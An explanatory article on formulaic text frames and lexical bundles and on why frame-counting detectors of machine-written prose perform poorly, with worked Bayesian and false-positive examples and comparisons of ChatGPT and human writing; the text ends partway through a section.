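# Formulaic text frames as a sign of machine-written prose, and why detection fails when the frames are varied

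## What text frames and polywords are

A text frame is a conventional pattern that organises a stretch of text. Many text frames have open slots for the writer to fill. "In this paper we explore ..." has one at its end, and each slot in "First ... Second ... Lastly ..." may hold several paragraphs. Text frames are a kind of formulaic language, the linguists' term for word combinations that people reuse more or less ready-made. A polyword, one of the smallest kinds of formulaic language, is a short fixed phrase that behaves like a single word, such as "by the way".

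These patterns have become interesting outside linguistics because of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models write fluent prose, and teachers and editors often want to know whether a person or a program wrote a text. If models use some frames much more often than people do, counting frames might be an easy way to tell, requiring only a list of phrases and a search function. Whether this works depends a good deal on which patterns one counts, and linguists have several overlapping names for them.

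### Language from ready-made pieces

The British linguist John Sinclair proposed the idiom principle, which says that people also have a large stock of phrases that they choose as single units, even though the phrases look as if they could be taken apart. He contrasted it with the open-choice principle, the traditional view that a sentence is a grammatical structure with slots that the speaker fills with single words. *The inseparability of lexis and grammar* (Römer, 2009) repeats Sinclair's example "of course", which is written as two words but works like "perhaps" or "maybe". The "of" in it is not the preposition that grammar books describe.

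A bolder version appears in *The Phrasal Lexicon* (1975), where Becker suspected that people speak mostly by "stitching together swatches of text that we have heard before", and that they build new phrases largely to adapt the old ones and fill the gaps. Becker found three patterns in the paper's own first sentence, "Like all other scientists, linguists wish they were physicists". "(Person) wishes (he/she) were (something)" expresses the main thought, and "Like (plural noun), ..." adds the comparison, with "all other (plural noun)" nested inside it. None of the three looks like a cliché. Becker's point was that people rely mostly on ordinary patterns like these, which nobody writes down when listing stock phrases.

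Becker estimated that a person knows roughly 25,000 such phrases, about as many as the single words they know. He owned a phrase dictionary with 25,000 entries, recognised about half of them, and judged that the dictionary lacked about half of the phrases that came to mind. The figure is a guess from one reader and one dictionary, and Becker called it a ballpark estimate.

Later researchers could measure how much language is formulaic because they had corpora, which are large searchable collections of real text. Cambridge Papers in ELT's *Learning language in chunks* (2019), a review for language teachers, cites a common estimate that nearly 60% of spoken language is formulaic to some degree, and slightly less of written language. The linguist Douglas Biber and colleagues counted only word sequences that recur often, and found that these made up 45% of the words in conversation and 21% in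 academic prose. The criteria differ, so neither set of figures is a definitive measure of formulaic language. The drop from conversation to academic prose is more informative, since Biber's team applied one approach to both. It also fits Becker's remark that a technical essay relies less on stock phrases than everyday storytelling does.

The usual explanation for why people rely on ready-made phrases is speed. TeachingEnglish's *Lexical approach 1* quotes the applied linguists James Nattinger and Jeanette DeCarrico, who argue that these phrases are quicker to retrieve and leave the speaker's attention free for the larger structure of what they are saying. The article also describes an informal test in which its writers asked friends and colleagues for an example of the word "figment". Everybody gave something like "a figment of his imagination", but hardly anybody could define the word.

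Researchers disagree about whether people store these sequences whole. Cambridge Papers in ELT report growing evidence, some of it from eye-tracking, that they do. But in 2004 experiments that the review also describes, Schmitt and colleagues used dictation and delayed recall and found that neither native nor non-native speakers consistently retrieved recurrent sequences as units. They warned against inferring storage in the mind from repetition in a corpus. Detecting machine prose doesn't require settling this dispute, because a count uses only what recurs on the page.

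### Two schemes for sorting the pieces

Michael Lewis, a writer on language teaching, coined the term "lexical approach" for a method built on phrases. According to Vance's *Lexical Approach* (2019), the slogan of Lewis's *The Lexical Approach* (1993) is that language consists of "grammaticalized lexis not lexicalized grammar". Lexis here means words together with the word combinations people remember, so the slogan means that phrases come first and grammar adjusts them. In *Implementing the Lexical Approach* (1997), Lewis wrote that "language consists of chunks which, when combined, produce continuous coherent text".

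*Lexical Approach to Second Language Teaching* (Moudraia, 2001), a two-page digest, lists the classes that most people attribute to Lewis. The first two are single words and polywords ("by the way", "upside down"). The third is collocations, which are words that occur together more often than chance would predict, such as "absolutely convinced". The fourth is institutionalised utterances, which are whole remarks for a familiar occasion, such as "I'll get it". The last is sentence frames and heads, such as "That is not as ... as you think" and "The problem was ...". The digest adds "even text frames" to this last class, with the examples "In this paper we explore ..." and "Firstly ...; Secondly ...; Finally ...".

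The word "even" marks text frames as an extension of the last class, and the label may not be Lewis's own. Moudraia credits the whole list to a 1997 chapter by Lewis. In Lewis's book of the same year, the main headings are words, polywords, collocations and expressions. Frames come under expressions, as "Frames, slots and fillers", and "Discourse-organising language" is a separate topic seven chapters later. No heading mentions text frames. It is safest to credit the term and its two examples to Moudraia's summary, and the general idea of frames and slots to Lewis.

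Lewis's polywords also include several kinds of phrase. Vance lists phrasal verbs ("fill out"), fillers ("sort of"), near-compounds ("the weather forecast") and short pragmatic phrases ("of course", "on the other hand"). Only the pragmatic phrases help to organise a text, so a detector that counted all polywords would mostly count ordinary vocabulary.

Nattinger and DeCarrico offered the other main scheme in their 1992 book *Lexical Phrases and Language Teaching*. For them "rancid butter" is a mere collocation: the two words attract each other, but the pair has no particular job in a conversation. "How do you do?" is a lexical phrase, because people use it to do something, namely greet. Leech (1994), in *Lexical Phrases and Language Teaching*, a review with the same title as the book, sets out their four categories, which run from frozen to freely variable:

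- polywords, such as "once and for all"
- institutionalised expressions, such as "nice meeting you"
- phrasal constraints, which are short phrases with some room for variation, such as "for ...", completed as "for instance"
- sentence builders, such as "let me start by/with X"

Becker's paper already used three of the four names. Nattinger and DeCarrico added a second label for function, so "once and for all" is a polyword that serves as a summariser, and "let me start with X" is a sentence builder that serves as a topic marker. Their scheme has no separate category for text frames and hardly needs one, because "In this paper we explore ..." would be a sentence builder in form and a text-organising phrase in function.

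Leech liked the book's aims but not its method. The authors recommended counting phrases in corpora but seemed to have collected their own by intuition, and Leech doubted that introspection could provide a representative sample at all. Later work supports this doubt. *Lexical frames in academic prose and conversation* used a computer to extract recurrent four-word patterns, with and without a gap, directly from texts. It found highly frequent frames that earlier research had missed, because most of that research had started from either a few frames that somebody thought of or frequent unbroken sequences. A list of "AI phrases" drawn up from memory will have the same problem, because it will contain the most conspicuous phrases, which may not be the most frequent.

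### Telling the kinds apart

Some terms in this field classify phrases by form or meaning, others by frequency, and "text frame" by function. Much of the confusion comes from treating these terms as competing categories.

An idiom is an expression whose meaning one cannot work out from its parts, such as "a wild goose chase". A lexical bundle is an unbroken word sequence that recurs above a set frequency and across a set number of texts, regardless of its meaning or grammar. Römer's examples, "as a result of" and "it is possible to", both stop in the middle of a construction. Requiring several texts excludes phrases that only one author favors. A phrase-frame is a recurring sequence with one variable position, such as "it is * to note", and the words that fill the position ("important", "interesting") are its slot fillers. Computers can find bundles and phrase-frames without using the words'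 meanings.

A text frame is harder to find because its definition depends on what the words do for the surrounding text, and because its parts may be far apart. If three hundred words separate "Firstly" from "Secondly", a program that processes four words at a time will treat them as two unrelated adverbs.

| Expression | Open slots | Most useful label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| by the way | none | polyword |
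| a wild goose chase | none | idiom |
| as a result of | none inside | lexical bundle |
| it is * to note | one | phrase-frame |
| Firstly ... Secondly ... Finally ... | three, of any length | text frame |
| on the other hand | none | polyword and lexical bundle; half of a text frame when "on the one hand" precedes it |
| it is worth noting that | one, after "that" | sentence frame; also a bundle wherever it is frequent enough |
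| not X but Y | two | sentence frame |

The last three rows are the hard cases. "On the other hand" is on both Vance's list of polywords and the list of bundles that Römer takes from Biber's team, and both are right. It is a polyword because its four words never change and mean roughly "however", and it is a bundle because it recurs often enough in academic writing. If "on the one hand" appears two sentences earlier, the two phrases form a text frame with two slots. The classification therefore depends partly on words outside the phrase, and a search for the four words returns the phrase both on its own and as part of a frame.

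"It is worth noting that" is an example of what Römer calls the introductory "it" pattern, in which an empty "it" stands in for a subject that comes later in the sentence. The pattern is very common in academic writing across disciplines. The phrase draws attention to the next claim but does little to organise the text, since it doesn't show where that claim fits in the argument. "Sentence frame" is therefore a better name for it than "text frame", which people often use. "It should be noted that" has the same function, so a count of either phrase alone misses uses of the other.

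"Not X but Y" fits almost none of the definitions. It cannot be a bundle because its fixed words do not form an unbroken sequence, and it is not a phrase-frame because it has two variable positions. Its only fixed words, "not" and "but", are two of the most common in English, so a crude search would catch sentences that lack the contrast, such as "I did not call but she came anyway". It would also miss "This is not a phone. It is a camera.", which makes the contrast without "but". Counting the pattern properly requires some grammatical analysis by a program, or a person to check the hits.

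### What frames do for a reader

Writers use text frames to introduce, order and conclude what they say. *Text organizing devices*, a guide to labelling such phrases in academic prose, has a category for phrases that state a purpose or plan, such as "The aim of this study is to shed some light on ..." and "I will now discuss each of these ...". Another category covers phrases that signal a sequence or a stage in the argument. Writers use "To sum up" and "Finally" to conclude. These phrases add nothing to the subject matter, but they save the reader effort. "The aim of this study is" tells readers what sort of statement will follow, and "secondly" tells them that one item in a series is over. Familiar phrases save the most effort, so an original substitute for "secondly" would work less well.

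This is why frames are so common in academic and student prose. Nearly every research article has to describe earlier work, point out what is missing and explain what the new work adds. UBC's *Lexical Bundles in Research Article Introductions* (2024), a handout from the University of British Columbia, sorts phrases by these tasks. It lists "little is known about the" and "there is a need to" for pointing out a gap, and "in the present study" and "in this paper we show that" for presenting one's own work. The handout calls all of them bundles, though several function as text frames. Students use similar templates, often because they were taught to.

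*Formulaic sequences in L1 student and expert academic writing in English*, a corpus study of native-speaker students and experts, starts from earlier findings that formulaic phrases are common in academic writing and help distinguish disciplines and groups of writers. Using the expected phrase marks a writer as a member of the community, so an author may have good reason to sound like everyone else in the field.

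Frame counts varied by genre before chatbots existed, so a high count is evidence of genre first, which complicates detection. A fair comparison sets machine-written abstracts beside human abstracts in the same field, and machine-written student essays beside human student essays. Comparing chatbot essays with newspaper columns would show a large difference in frames even if the chatbot wrote exactly as students do.

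### The terms of detection

A base model is a language model trained only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as in a list, instead of an answer. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly. The chatbots most people use are instruction-tuned, so they produce most of the prose that a teacher or editor would want to detect. Results for one type of model may not hold for the other.

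A marker is a word, phrase or frame that is more common in machine text than in comparable human text. A frame-based detector uses only how often listed frames and phrases occur. A learned detector is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, that learns its own cues from human and machine texts. Those cues may include frames and much else, so a learned detector's success isn't evidence that frames alone would have been enough.

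Most detectors give each text a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that land above the threshold. At a rate of 1%, a university that checks 2,000 essays, all written by honest students, will wrongly flag about 20. Raising the threshold lowers the rate, but the detector then misses more machine texts.

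AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three machine texts score 9, 6 and 4, and three human texts score 7, 3 and 2. The machine text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. But to avoid accusing any of the three human authors, the detector can flag only texts that score above 7, so it catches just one of the three machine texts. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore perform poorly at the low false positive rates that matter when someone's degree is at stake.

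The case for a frame-based detector rests on four premises, and each could fail while the ones before it hold.

1. Machines use frames differently from people. The difference has to show up against people writing the same kind of text, and it has to last from one model to the next if a list of markers is to stay useful.
2. A program can count the difference. This is easy for "on the other hand" and hard for "not X but Y".
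3. The count identifies a single text. Two large collections can differ clearly on average while the individual texts in them overlap almost completely, and a short essay may contain only a handful of frames.
4. The count survives rewriting and editing. Anyone who knows which frames are on the list can practise deliberate variation, which means changing a text's frames and keeping its content, by instructing the model, by running the text through a paraphrasing program or by hand.

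## How frame counts become a detector

A frame-based detector needs a collection of machine texts, a comparable collection of human texts, a list of frames that occur at different rates in the two, and a rule that turns the counts in a new text into a verdict. Two statisticians used such a rule in the early 1960s, long before language models, to work out who had written twelve newspaper essays.

### The Federalist Papers

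In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published the Federalist Papers, essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Lists later attributed to Hamilton and to Madison disagree about who wrote twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, studied the dispute using stylometry, the measurement of writing habits to infer who or what wrote a text. Sentence length didn't distinguish the two men, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words per sentence and Madison 34.59. Single words such as "upon" worked better. Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once per six thousand.

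To turn such counts into a probability, they used Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed count is if Madison wrote the paper than if Hamilton did. In one of their simplified examples, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and a disputed paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. The chance of exactly four is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, so the likelihood ratio is about 10 to 1 for Madison. A reader who started out undecided should now give odds of about 10 to 1 for Madison, while one who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still believe in Hamilton, but only at about 100 to 1. If the words are independent, one can multiply their ratios or add the logarithms.

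A detector uses the same formula, with "a machine" and "a person" in place of the two names. This problem is harder because "a person" could be anybody, whereas Hamilton was one man with fairly steady habits.

Mosteller and Wallace put much of their work into deciding which words to count. They avoided words like "war", whose rate depends on whether a paper discusses armies or voting, calling them contextual and considering them dangerous. They preferred function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. According to Gill and Swartz (2011), function words are usually chosen because they don't depend on the topic and because they reflect a writer's unconscious preferences.

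Function words are also common enough to estimate their rates. A 2,000-word Federalist paper typically contains "to" some 60 to 90 times. Mosteller and Wallace found that eight common words (to, this, there, on, of, by, an, also) provided more evidence than all the rare words they called markers, such as "whilst". This surprised them, because even one "whilst" pointed to Madison. They concluded that Madison very probably wrote all twelve papers.

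*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) also found only modest differences in vocabulary when it compared 258 prize-nominated novels with 1,400 machine-written chapters. The most distinctive machine word was "not", which is common in all kinds of writing. A list of text frames relies instead on phrasing that is mostly rare, and many of the frames belong to one genre.

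### Choosing comparable texts

The human texts should predate chatbots, and the machine texts should match them in genre and topic. To match them, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, took a corpus of 500 British texts in many genres, each about 2,000 words long, and asked a model to continue the first 500 words of each in the same style. They compared the results with the remaining 1,500 or so human words, so every machine text has a human counterpart with the same opening.

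This design suits research better than university use, because students don't usually ask a chatbot to continue someone else's article. A detector for essays should be trained on essays written for the same assignments. The training texts also need cleaning, because chatbots often began with a remark such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style". Milička and colleagues deleted these remarks from the main version of their corpus. A detector trained on the uncleaned texts would do very well by recognizing the remarks, but would do worse once someone deleted them.

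### Extracting bundles and phrase-frames

To find lexical bundles, a program counts every word sequence of a fixed length, usually four words, across all the texts. It then discards sequences that fall below a minimum frequency or appear in too few texts. Hyland (2012), in *Bundles in Academic Discourse*, reports that researchers have set the minimum frequency at 10, 20 or 40 occurrences per million words, and the minimum number of texts at three to five or at 10% of the total.

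The spread requirement is as useful for machine texts as for human ones. In the Czech half of Milička and colleagues' corpus, one model broke down while writing one text and repeated the word for "against" over and over. That text alone put "against against against" among the ten most frequent sequences in the whole machine collection.

The frequency threshold is less reliable in small collections. In 100,000 words, 20 per million means two occurrences, which many phrases can reach by chance. Hyland warns that small corpora produce many more bundles than large ones of the same kind, so someone who builds a detector from 200 essays will find a long list of "machine phrases", many of them coincidences.

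To extract phrase-frames, the program also replaces each inner word of a four-word sequence in turn with a blank, so "it is important to" yields "it * important to" and "it is * to". It then groups the sequences that share a frame, such as "it is necessary to" and "it is possible to" under "it is * to". Namkung and Römer (2023), in *Formulaic Language Development in Asian Learners of English*, did this with a free text-search program and kept the 100 most frequent frames. The extra step is useful for academic prose. Biber (2009) found that most multi-word patterns in academic writing consist of fixed function words around a variable slot, whereas those in conversation tend to be fixed throughout.

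Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) went further in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*. They replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" counted as the same template. They did not claim that templates can detect machine text.

O'Donnell, Römer and Ellis note that there is little agreement on how to define and measure formulaic sequences, so the detector's builder has to choose a definition before counting and keep to it. A person also has to check the raw list, because some entries overlap and others aren't signs of machine writing. "On the other hand the" contains "on the other hand", so counting both would count one phrase twice. Reviewers checked 80 candidate sentence openers for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) and confirmed 94%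 as overused machine phrasing. The rest were genre conventions such as "once upon a time".

### Correcting for length

Chatbots often write more than people do. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), the machine texts averaged 466 words and the human ones 273. If both groups used a frame at the same rate per word, it would appear 70% more often in each machine text, on average. The usual correction is to count the frame's uses per 1,000 words. At least one working detector includes such a measure, called "AI phrase density".

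Correcting for length can remove a large difference between machine and human text. Shaib and colleagues asked models to summarise film reviews, and 98% of GPT-4o's summaries contained at least one common six-word template, against 46% of the human summaries. But the rates per word were almost equal, at 0.041 templates for GPT-4o and 0.040 for people. Llama-3's rate was nearly four times the human rate, so some of the differences between machines and people were real. On medical evidence reviews, a very formulaic genre, GPT-4o produced fewer templates per word than the human authors.

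Rates have a weakness in short texts, because they move in large jumps. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) calculated rates per thousand words for opinion pieces that averaged about 275 words. At that length, a single "perhaps" gives a rate of 3.6 per thousand, and a second one doubles it. A plain rate also treats zero occurrences in 1,000 words the same as zero in 3,000, though Mosteller and Wallace pointed out that these are quite different information.

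Dividing by length doesn't correct every measure for differences in length. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) studied how far human and machine texts can be compressed. Compressibility depends on length in a more complicated way, so the study compared only documents of similar length.

### What fills the slot

Two sources can use a phrase-frame equally often and still fill it differently. Slot entropy measures how unpredictable the slot filler is. If p is the share of a frame's occurrences that a given filler accounts for, then

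H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the fillers and the answer is in bits. Suppose, as an invented example, that people fill "it is * to" with "important", "necessary", "possible" and "useful" equally often. Each share is 0.25, and the entropy is 2 bits. A model that writes "important" 90% of the time and divides the rest among the other three has an entropy of about 0.63 bits, so its choice is easier to guess than a coin toss, which has 1 bit.

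Real machine text does seem less varied in roughly this way. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) built simple statistical models of four-word sequences, one from human text and one from machine text. After the same three words, the model built from human text produced a wider range of fourth words. Human text can also lack variety. Namkung and Römer found that the frames in learners' essays were less variable at lower levels of English.

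Slot entropy describes a collection and is nearly useless for a single essay. If "it is * to" occurs once, the slot's entropy is zero no matter who wrote the essay. Five occurrences can give at most 2.32 bits, so a comparison of two collections should use the same number of occurrences from each.

A detector can still use the information by giving each filler its own likelihood ratio. In the invented example, the frame has a ratio of 1, so its presence alone isn't evidence either way. But when the frame occurs, "important" is 3.6 times as likely from the machine (90% against 25%), and each of the other fillers is 7.5 times as likely from a person.

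### From counts to a verdict

The simplest likelihood ratio for a frame is the share of machine texts that contain it divided by the share of human texts that do. "A testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in Milička and colleagues' English machine texts and never in the human corpus, which would make the ratio infinite. A detector using that ratio would classify any text containing the phrase as machine-written with certainty, even if a person wrote it. But finding no occurrences in a million words is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per million, so it is only safe to claim a ratio of around 50.

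Mosteller and Wallace's more general remedy was to move the two authors' rates closer together before using them. In the real data, Hamilton used "also" 0.28 times per thousand words and Madison 0.70 times, which Mosteller and Wallace adjusted to 0.31 and 0.67. They did this because words are selected for having rates that look far apart, and some of that difference is due to chance.

The following example is invented, but the arithmetic is what a real detector would do. Three frames occur in texts of a certain length as follows:

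| Frame | Machine texts | Human texts | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| B | 24% | 8% | 3 |
| C | 20% | 5% | 4 |

Suppose a text contains all three frames. If the frames are independent, the combined ratio is 5 × 3 × 4 = 60. Suppose also that 10% of the texts in the pile are machine-written. The answer depends heavily on this assumption. The initial odds are then 1 to 9, the final odds are 60 to 9, and the probability that a machine wrote this text is 87%.

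Very few texts contain all three frames. The share of machine texts that do is 0.30 × 0.24 × 0.20, or 1.44%. Among 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are machine-written, the rule flags about 14 machine texts and about 2 human ones, and misses the other 986 machine texts. The absence of all three frames is also weak evidence of human writing, because 43% of machine texts have none of them. It lowers the probability that a text is machine-written only from 10% to about 5%.

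The obvious response is to lower the cutoff:

| The rule flags texts with | Machine texts caught, of 1,000 | Human texts flagged, of 9,000 | Share of flagged texts that are machine-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all three frames | 14 | 2 | 87% |
| at least two | 151 | 102 | 60% |
| at least one | 574 | 1,606 | 26% |

These frames are three to five times as common in machine text as in human text, a large difference for a writing habit, but they make a poor detector because most texts of either kind contain one or none. Flagging texts with two or more frames misses 85% of the machine texts, and two in five of the flagged texts are human-written.

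The cutoff also has to come from fresh texts. In a simpler analysis alongside their main one, Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted words on half of the papers of known authorship and tested them on the other half. The two authors' scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on the first half, but only 4.5 apart on the second. "Upon" performed even better on the second half, while words with more meaning, such as "vigor" and "destruction", lost most of their power. For the same reason, if a builder chooses and tests a frame list on the same essays, the list will look better than it is, and the exaggeration grows with the number of frames the builder searched through.

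### Frames that occur together

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, within machine texts and within human texts, the presence of one frame doesn't make another more likely. Text frames often break this condition, since a writer who begins with "Firstly" will usually go on to write "Secondly". If "Firstly", "Secondly" and "Finally" each had a ratio of 5 and always appeared together, multiplying would give 125, but the correct combined ratio would still be 5 because the three words reflect one decision.

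Genre has the same effect but is harder to notice. Suppose that a fifth of the human texts in the invented example are formal essays, and that frames A, B and C occur in 26%, 32% and 21% of them but in only 1%, 2% and 1% of the other human texts. The overall human rates are still 6%, 8% and 5%, so nothing in the first table changes. But about 0.35% of human texts now contain all three frames, whereas multiplying the overall rates gives 0.024%. The pile of 10,000 would hold about 31 such human texts instead of 2. If the frames remain independent in the machine texts, the true likelihood ratio is about 4, and the probability that a flagged text is machine-written falls from 87% to 31%. Nearly all the wrongly flagged authors would have written formal essays.

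Machine texts have genres too, and if their frames also cluster, the error shrinks. Correlation can even make the evidence look weaker than it is. Mosteller and Wallace checked their data and suggested deflating the odds by only about 9%, but they had deliberately chosen words that don't depend on topic. There is no reason to expect so small a correction for "in this paper we", "the aim of this study is" and "further research is needed", which tend to appear in the same kind of document.

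Repetition within a text creates a similar problem. A writer who has just used a phrase is likely to use it again, so the second occurrence is weaker evidence than the first. One of Madison's papers, for example, uses "according" unusually often. That word alone gave odds of more than 13,000 to 1 for Madison under a model that treats each occurrence as independent, but about 12 to 1 under a model that lets a writer's rate vary from paper to paper.

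Forensic linguists, who assess evidence about authorship for courts, therefore don't simply multiply. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) uses the standard alternative, logistic regression. This method uses texts of known origin to set a weight for each measure's score, taking the other measures into account, and converts the weighted scores into one likelihood ratio. Two frames that always occur together would then share the weight of one. The method needs enough texts that contain several of the frames at once, and such texts are scarce.

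### Why short texts defeat rare frames

Mosteller and Wallace give a formula that shows what length does. For a frame that occurs m times per thousand words in machine text and h times in human text,

ln(likelihood ratio) = x ln(m/h) − w(m − h)

where x is the number of occurrences in the text and w is its length in thousands of words. Each occurrence adds a fixed amount of evidence. The second term is the evidence from silence, since the longer a text goes without a machine frame, the more it looks human.

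For a rare frame in a short text, both terms are usually close to zero. At 163 occurrences per million words, "a testament to the" should appear in about 8% of 500-word machine texts. When it does, the ratio is about 50. In the other 92%, the ratio is 0.92, which is hardly evidence. A common word is informative whether or not it appears. Hamilton, for example, would be expected to use "upon" six times in a 2,000-word Federalist paper, so its absence alone favours Madison by nearly 300 to 1.

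Even the most familiar frames are rare by this standard. "On the other hand", by far the most frequent four-word bundle in the academic prose Hyland describes, occurs about 100 times per million words. At that rate, a 300-word answer has about a 3% chance of containing it.

A longer list of frames improves detection. Suppose a detector counts 50 independent frames, each occurring 100 times per million words in machine text and 20 times in human text. A 500-word machine text then contains 2.5 of them on average, and a human text 0.5. Flagging texts with four or more occurrences catches about 24% of the machine texts and wrongly flags about 0.2% of the human ones. At 2,000 words, a cutoff of eight or more catches 78% and wrongly flags about 0.1%. So frame counting can work well in theory, given long texts and dozens of frames that are all five times as common in machine prose and don't cluster.

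A longer text improves the chance of a clear attribution but doesn't guarantee one. Federalist No. 55 is about 2,000 words long, but it contains few of either author's markers, and its common words favoured neither man. Mosteller and Wallace put the odds for Madison at 80 to 1, the weakest result of the twelve, and called their evidence on that paper weak.

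## How machine and human frames differ, and how the difference changes between models

A frame-based detector can only work if machines use frames differently from people who write the same kind of text. Many researchers have looked for such differences, but mostly in one model. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviews 44 studies, 25 of which used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Forty of the studies used English texts, and only nine tried more than one prompt. Much of what people believe about "AI style" therefore describes how one model from 2022 responded to one wording of a request. The early studies still show what kinds of difference to look for, but their figures are out of date.

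### ChatGPT's essays and students' essays

Jiang and Hyland (2024), in *Does ChatGPT argue like students?*, counted three-word lexical bundles in argumentative essays by ChatGPT and by British students taking A-levels, the exams at the end of secondary school. Hyland (2026), in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, reviews five studies of the same two essay collections and describes the collections in more detail. Each contains 145 essays of around 500 words on transport, boxing, the lottery and Britain's relationship with the EU. The prompt told ChatGPT that it was a "competent university-student writer" and asked for a persuasive style. Hyland (2026) describes the human writers as university students aged 18 to 22, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT was compared with school or university students.

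ChatGPT used fewer bundles than the students, which suggests that machine prose is not simply more formulaic than human prose. A detector that counted every recurrent phrase would have flagged the students' writing as machine-written.

ChatGPT's bundles also had a higher type/token ratio, which Jiang and Hyland took to suggest that the bundles were "more rigid and formulaic". The ratio is the number of different bundles (types) divided by the total number of times that bundles occur (tokens), so a higher ratio means less repetition. Suppose the students use 50 different bundles a total of 500 times, and ChatGPT uses 40 different bundles a total of 250 times. The students' ratio is 0.10, and they use each bundle ten times on average. ChatGPT's ratio is 0.16, and it uses each bundle about six times. If anything, the higher ratio suggests that ChatGPT's bundles were less formulaic.

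Even that conclusion would be shaky, because the ratio tends to fall as the number of bundle occurrences grows and more of them repeat bundles already counted. ChatGPT had fewer occurrences, so its ratio would probably have been higher whatever its style. As with slot entropy, a fair comparison would use the same number of occurrences from each side.

"Rigid" could also mean that the slots in ChatGPT's phrases rarely vary, but the ratio doesn't show this either. Filling "the * of" with "role", "cost" and "history" produces three types of bundle, while always writing "the role of" produces one, so rigid slots would tend to lower the ratio. Slot entropy would be a better test. Hyland repeats "rigid" in the review and infers it from the lower frequency of bundles, which is no better as evidence.

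Jiang and Hyland found that ChatGPT relied more than students did on bundles built around nouns and prepositions, which it used for abstract description and to structure the essay. The students more often used bundles to express how certain they were or to bring themselves into the argument.

Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, found a similar split in metadiscourse, the language writers use to organise their text and deal with their readers. Interactive metadiscourse organises the text ("in addition"), while interactional metadiscourse expresses an attitude or involves the reader ("perhaps", "you may wonder"). ChatGPT's essays were coherent and logically organised but had significantly less interactional metadiscourse. Hyland adds that ChatGPT often relied on "moreover", "in addition" and "this essay will ...", and used very few phrases for restating a point and almost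 no personal asides.

Early ChatGPT had favourite text frames, of the kind that teachers recommend. But much of the difference between its writing and human writing lay in what it left out, such as asides and questions to the reader. Their absence is weak evidence that any particular essay is machine-written, because many students also write 500 words without either.

### Similar grammar, different wording

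Casal, Stewart and Windsor (2025), in *"It is important to consult" a linguist*, counted more abstract patterns called verb-argument constructions. Each consists of a verb and the phrases that complete it, such as a verb with a direct object ("avoid sugary foods") or a subject with a linking verb and an adjective ("it is important"). They compared a human expert's answer to each of 3,932 questions about money and 1,237 about health with four machine answers: two from GPT-3.5 (one through the ChatGPT website and one through OpenAI's programming interface, or API), one from GPT-4 and one from GPT-4o.

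People and machines favoured much the same constructions. The answers contained hundreds of them, but only 16 appeared in any of the ten top-ten lists, one for the people and one for each of the four sets of machine answers in each of the two fields. The most common constructions made up a larger share of the machine answers. In finance, for example, a verb with a direct object and no subject of its own accounted for 6.9% of the human constructions and between 10.0% and 12.7% of the machine ones.

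The words inside the constructions differed much more. In the medical answers from the ChatGPT website, the most common construction was a subject with a linking verb and an adjective, and 45.8% of its uses were "it is important" or "it's important". The phrase "consult a healthcare", followed by a word such as "professional", appeared 368 times in the machine answers and never in the human experts' answers. The experts gave the same advice in wording that varied with the case, such as "consult cardiologist as soon as possible".

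Raw counts like these exaggerate the difference, because the study had four machine answers for every human one and the machine answers were longer. On medical questions, GPT-4o averaged 462 words per answer and the human experts 92. Based on these averages, the machine medical answers total about 1.58 million words and the human ones about 114,000. "Consult" with a direct object occurred 714 times in the machine answers and 35 times in the human ones, about 20 times as often in total but only about 1.5 times as often per word. "Consult a healthcare" still shows a large difference after adjusting for the amount of text. It occurred about 233 times per million words in the machine answers and never in the human sample, which is compatible with a true human rate of up to about 26 per million. The longer phrase is therefore a good marker, at least for medical advice from these models, while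 the verb alone is nearly useless.

Casal and colleagues also recorded which verbs introduce a clause, as in "note that" and "ensure that". The percentages below are shares of that construction in the finance answers:

| Verb | Human experts | GPT-3.5 (website) | GPT-3.5 (API) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| note | 5.9% | 26.0% | 14.8% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| ensure | at most 1.7% | 12.7% | 28.5% | 28.2% | 33.9% |

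"It's important to note that" was one of the strongest markers of text from the first ChatGPT. By GPT-4, the share of "note" had fallen to half the human figure, so the phrase had become slight evidence of a human author in this kind of text. Over the same period, "ensure" went from common to very common. The models were answering the same questions, so a change of topic can't explain these shifts.

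### Frames with the words removed

A text can also repeat a pattern without repeating any words. Shaib and colleagues describe syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of four to eight parts of speech. These are in effect frames in which every position is a slot. One template is verb, article, adjective, conjunction, adjective, noun. The phrase "creates a unique and intense viewing" fits it, as would "offers a warm and funny portrait". This template appeared in 103 of 500 film summaries by the language model OLMo-7B. A search for fixed phrases would miss most of these matches because the adjectives change with the film.

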